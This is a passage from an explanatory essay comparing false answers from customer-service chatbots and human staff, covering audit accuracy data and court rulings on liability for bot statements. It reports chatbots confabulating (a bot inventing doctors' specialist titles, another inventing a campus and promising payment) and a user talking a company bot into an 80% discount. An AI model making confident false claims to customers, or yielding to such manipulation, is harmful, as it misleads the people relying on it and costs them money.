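People make things up too, even without brain damage. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. All four were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

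The shoppers gave reasons that had little to do with their choice, apparently without intending to deceive. Models do something similar. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) found that when models tuned compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, their changes often worked although their explanations of why were coherent but wrong. An agent who defends a refund rule with "it's for hygiene reasons" may be doing much the same thing, but the rule itself may be true even though the reason is false.

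Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has used an example of human error that is closer to a model's false facts. In 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former White House lawyer, testified in detail about conversations on the Watergate cover-up, without knowing that recordings of them would become public. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with the transcripts. Most of the remarks Dean attributed to Nixon at one meeting were not on the tape, although Dean was right that Nixon was part of a cover-up. Hinton argues that people also reconstruct memories from what seems plausible, and can be sincere and specific about details that are wrong.

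That seems right as a description of memory, and it undermines any claim that confabulation is unique to machines. But Dean got the substance right and the details wrong, which is less reassuring in customer service, where a customer asking about a refund limit needs the detail. Good help desks therefore give their agents scripts and search tools rather than relying on their memory.

In the Medicare audit, the GAO traced most of the inaccurate answers to scripts that staff didn't open, chose wrongly, didn't read far enough or misunderstood. This also suggests that pure invention is not the main problem with staff. Nobody had written the false rule about the car trunk, but it came from a misread word in a real document, whereas Sam's rule had no known source document.

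### Whether a correction lasts

Training can make staff more accurate. After poor results in 2001, the IRS worked out which kinds of question its phone staff got wrong, trained the people who needed it, and had managers certify them before the next tax season. Within a year, accuracy rose from 79% to 85% on tax law and from 88% to 91% on questions about taxpayers' own returns.

Such gains may not last. TIGTA read the IRS's quality reviews of its phone service from October 2020 to July 2025 and found that many of the same faults recurred, such as incomplete research and wrong transfers. At the walk-in offices, auditors got correct answers 51% of the time in 2002, 70% in 2003, 67% in 2004 and 54% in 2025. The questions differed, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest steady improvement.

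One reason is that every new employee has to learn the same lessons, and the Medicare line more than doubled its staff in the first half of 2004. Another is that managers may reward things other than accuracy. In Canada, accuracy and completeness made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while keeping to schedule and handling calls quickly made up 45%. The agency spent over 130,000 hours in a year evaluating calls but only 2,200 hours, less than half an hour per agent, on the coaching, feedback or training that followed.

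A company can correct a bot everywhere at once. If a shop replaces last year's returns page, every later conversation can draw on the new one, and no employee has to remember the change. This is probably the strongest argument for bots, and it applies to the errors that make them dangerous because they are repeated to every customer.

Correcting a chatbot works best when a document caused the error. If the model invented the rule, a new instruction may stop the error for one wording of the question but not another, and switching to a newer model may bring it back. The shop would need to keep a list of past false answers and ask those questions again after every change. Better scripts can likewise prevent some errors by staff. Listing the exempt kinds of income in the first Medicare script might have prevented many of the 55 wrong answers.

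Neither kind of correction reaches customers who have already been misled. The Canadian auditors found that when the agency's evaluators caught an inaccurate answer, nobody corrected what the caller had been told.

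## Who is responsible for a bot's false statement

When a customer loses money by acting on a bot's false answer, either the customer or the company has to bear the loss. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, issued the best-known ruling on this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because a close relative has died. The bot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to another page of the website, where the policy excluded trips already taken.

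Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an agent quoted a fare of about C$380 each way. The evidence does not show whether the agent mentioned applying for the discount after the trip. Moffatt then booked two flights at full price, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the bot had used "misleading words".

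The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement on which someone else relies. Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. Relying on it caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the bot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", words that commentators often misattribute to Air Canada. It called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the bot was part of the website, for which the airline was responsible.

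Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the bot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another.

It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. Moffatt had claimed C$880, but the discounted tickets would also have carried taxes and airport charges. (The tribunal's own figures actually give damages of C$670.88, so two mistakes in addition cost Moffatt C$20.)

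The Air Canada case is about who is responsible for a bot's words, however the bot produced them. It is not evidence about language models, although people usually cite it as an example of AI hallucination. The chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its bot worked. The bot may well have picked a reply that an employee had written. The decision also has limited weight on the question of responsibility, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

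### Rulings since Moffatt

Later cases concern either a company's own bot, as Moffatt did, or a general AI product that answers questions on any subject.

| Case | AI system | Who sued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt, Canada, 2024 | Airline's own bot | Customer | C$812.02 for the customer |
| Hamm, Germany, May 2026 | Cosmetic clinic's own bot | Consumer association | Injunction, open to appeal |
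| Munich, Germany, May 2026 | Google's AI search summaries | Two publishers | Interim injunction, open to appeal |
| Hangzhou, China, January 2026 | General chatbot | User | Claim dismissed, final |
| Walters, US, 2025 | ChatGPT | Man whom ChatGPT described falsely | Judgment for OpenAI |

The Hamm case is the closest to Moffatt, and it does seem to involve a confabulation. Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments, and its two directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025 the bot on its website answered three questions about their qualifications, calling them specialists first in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, and finally in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sued to stop the claims.

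According to Aesthetify, its contractor gave the bot only the company's web pages and FAQs, none of which contained the error. The website had at some point advertised other doctors at the practice as specialists, so the model may have extended this to the directors, though that is a guess.

Aesthetify argued that the bot generated its answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind them. The higher regional court in Hamm disagreed and regarded the bot as a technical tool. It compared the bot with a contract-drafting program that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had attributed to its operator in 2021. Aesthetify had chosen to use the bot, and the changes it quickly made after the association complained helped to prove that it could control the bot. The company had added an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that blocks the German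 word for a medical specialist.

The court added that Aesthetify should have foreseen the problem, since patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications. A shop would also struggle to argue that questions about refunds were unforeseeable.

Under the judgment, Aesthetify faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each future culpable violation and must pay €260 for the association's warning letter. The court awarded no compensation to patients, and the association did not have to show that the bot had misled any of them. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

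The Munich ruling came 16 days later and drew much more attention. Google's AI summaries had answered a search for a publisher and the German word for "scam" with "Yes", followed by a list of dubious practices. The summaries linked two publishers to companies unrelated to them. The regional court, LG München I (2026), pointed out that the source shown first did not mention the publishers.

Search engines in Germany are normally liable for the pages they list only after someone has notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to Google's summaries because they contained claims that weren't on any of the linked pages. The owners of those pages had never made the claims, so the publishers could not have sued them. The court left open whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained and Google still hadn't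 compared the text with its sources. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues that the Munich principle covers any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. That may be right, but the Hamm ruling supports it better. The publishers in Munich complained that the summaries had damaged their reputation, which is a different wrong from misleading a customer. They had not relied on the summaries themselves. German courts don't always rule against the AI company. PPC Land notes that a Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for a false summary, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

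The Chinese case began in June 2025, when a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the chatbot made up a campus and repeated the claim in later replies. Its replies then included a promise to pay Liang 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and a suggestion that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

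Cai, in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, gives the court's three main findings. First, an AI is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the developer. Second, a chatbot is a service, so a user has to prove that the developer was at fault, unlike with a defective product. Third, the developer was not at fault, because it had warned users about the chatbot's limits and taken steps against hallucinations, while Liang had shown no actual harm. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the approach of Chinese courts as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy".

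In an American case, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT warns users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. A similar case against Google concerns its AI summary, which falsely identified the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. That case was still pending in Ontario in June 2026, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026) in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*

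The Hangzhou and Georgia rulings are weak precedents for a shop's bot. A shop presents its bot as a source of the shop's own rules, whereas the developer of a general chatbot doesn't present it as an authority on a particular university. The shop also has the right answer and can supply it.

### Bots and employees

The Canadian tribunal called the bot part of a website, and the Hamm court called it a technical tool. Neither treated it as an employee. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the two rulings as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to a bot's statements as to fixed text on a website.

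For the customer, the result is often the same whether a bot or an employee made the false statement, because the company has to answer for both. But negligence claims work differently. An employer is normally liable if an employee carelessly misinforms a customer, however good the training was. A bot can't be careless, so the claim depends on whether the company took enough care over the bot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had not, but didn't say what would have been enough. A company that tests its bot thoroughly and checks every reply against its documents could argue that a rare false answer is not negligence, though it is unclear whether that would succeed. The argument would be less useful against a German injunction, which doesn't require fault.

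Schneier and Sanders want the law to treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise, they argue, companies could escape liability for mistakes by replacing their staff with software. The main counterargument is that liability slows innovation. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the Hangzhou court made a version of this argument when it warned against making developers liable without fault. The concern is reasonable for a chatbot that people can ask about anything, but much less persuasive for a bot that gives a shop's refund limit.

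### When a promise binds the company

Moffatt won compensation for a false statement. A customer might instead argue that the bot's promise became part of a contract, which the company has to honour. The tribunal did not consider this argument.

The argument usually relies on apparent authority, a doctrine from agency law. An agent has actual authority to do what the company has permitted, and apparent authority to do what the company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe it has permitted. If a shop assistant gives 10% off without permission, the sale will probably stand, because customers expect assistants to be allowed to give small discounts. If the assistant offers to sell the whole shop, there is no apparent authority, because no reasonable customer would believe the company had permitted it.

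Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that a bot has apparent authority when it carries the company's branding and has an official customer service role. The company can limit what the bot offers, but customers can't tell which promises the company has approved. One difficulty is that agents are traditionally people or companies. City News Service quotes the Hangzhou court as ruling that an AI "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent". A court could avoid this problem by treating the promise as the company's own, made through software, much as an online checkout completes a sale without staff.

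The customer would still have to show that the promise was definite and reasonable to believe, and that they accepted it, for example by placing an order. In common-law countries, a promise made after the purchase may not bind the company, because the customer gives nothing new in return.

The two kinds of claim can be worth different amounts. Suppose the kettle shop's bot falsely tells a customer that anyone who buys a €100 kettle can claim half the price back afterwards. If the promise is part of the contract, the shop owes €50. A claim for misrepresentation covers only what the customer lost by believing the bot. A customer who would otherwise have bought an equally good kettle for €70 has lost €30, and one who would have bought the €100 kettle anyway has lost nothing. The distinction made little difference in Moffatt's case, because the tribunal based the damages on the discounted fare,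 which gave Moffatt roughly what the bot had promised.

Hinojosa describes a less sympathetic customer from a February 2026 Reddit post. The customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British company's bot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Assuming the story is true, the customer would have trouble showing that they reasonably believed the company meant to offer such a discount, which is much harder to believe than a 90-day limit for bereavement fares.

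Many false answers understate the customer's rights. These don't normally change the contract. If the kettle shop's terms allow 60 days for returns, a customer still has 60 days even if the bot says 21. Sam's email could not by itself have limited Cursor's subscribers to one device. But customers can't insist on their rights until they learn that the answer was false, and by then the 60 days may be over. They would then need to argue, as Moffatt did, that the company should compensate them for what its bot told them.

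### Disclaimers

Warnings helped the developers in Hangzhou and Georgia, but similar defences have failed for companies' own bots. Air Canada was held liable even though it linked to the correct page, and the Hamm court rejected Aesthetify's argument that people know chatbots make mistakes. The court found that many consumers trust computers more than people, and added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the bot if it expected customers to distrust it.

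Neither case tested an explicit term under which customers agree not to rely on the bot. Air Canada claimed that its conditions of carriage protected it but never produced the relevant text, so the tribunal rejected the defence. The Munich court mentioned that Google's summaries contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have helped Google. But it also held that being able to check a statement doesn't usually free whoever made it from liability.

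A disclaimer matters mainly to whether it was reasonable for the customer to rely on the bot's statement. A general notice that AI can make mistakes seems weak here, since such notices did little in most experiments to help people recognise false answers. A notice that only staff can approve refunds above €100 would probably count for more, since it limits what the bot appears authorised to promise. Hinojosa would give standard disclaimers no effect, arguing that companies could otherwise cut costs with bots and leave customers to pay for the errors.

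The Hamm court also left open whether a company is responsible when a user provokes the error with a leading question. That could matter if the kettle customer assumes that 40 days is too late and the bot agrees. The customer did prompt the mistake, but people who don't know a rule often include a wrong guess when they ask about it.

### New York City's proposed rules

Lawsuits are slow. Moffatt waited 15 months for C$812.02. New York City has proposed rules that would let a regulator act instead. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published them on 20 October 2026, and the city's administration calls them the first of their kind in the country (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

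New York City's proposed rules would require companies to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an automated system. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, the requirement covers phone menus as well as AI chatbots, and failing to disclose this would be a deceptive trade practice.

According to Brinsa's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026), the city would also treat it as a deceptive and unconscionable practice to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably send people to useless menus or give them "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information". If a company offers no way to reach a person, the city would presume a violation unless the company can show otherwise. Letting customers reach a person in a single step, such as pressing 0, and giving them an estimate of the wait would be enough.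 When staff are unavailable or the queue is too long, the company could offer an alternative such as a callback. Each violation would cost $525 to $3,500, plus restitution to the customers harmed.

Under one provision, which applies well beyond chatbots, relying on a technology would not be a defence to a violation of any law or rule that the department enforces. This would rule out the argument that Air Canada and Aesthetify tried, at least in cases the department brings.

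The proposal seems mainly designed for customers stuck in "doom loops" (Gold, 2026, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York*). It would do less for someone who has received a confident false answer. Whether a single wrong answer would break the rule depends on whether "repeatedly and unreasonably" applies to answers as well as menus. A customer who believes the answer may also see no reason to use the right to reach a person.

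The record-keeping rules have a similar gap. At least once a year, companies would have to count how many automated conversations were resolved without a transfer to staff, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Neither figure would identify customers who gave up because they believed a false refund limit.
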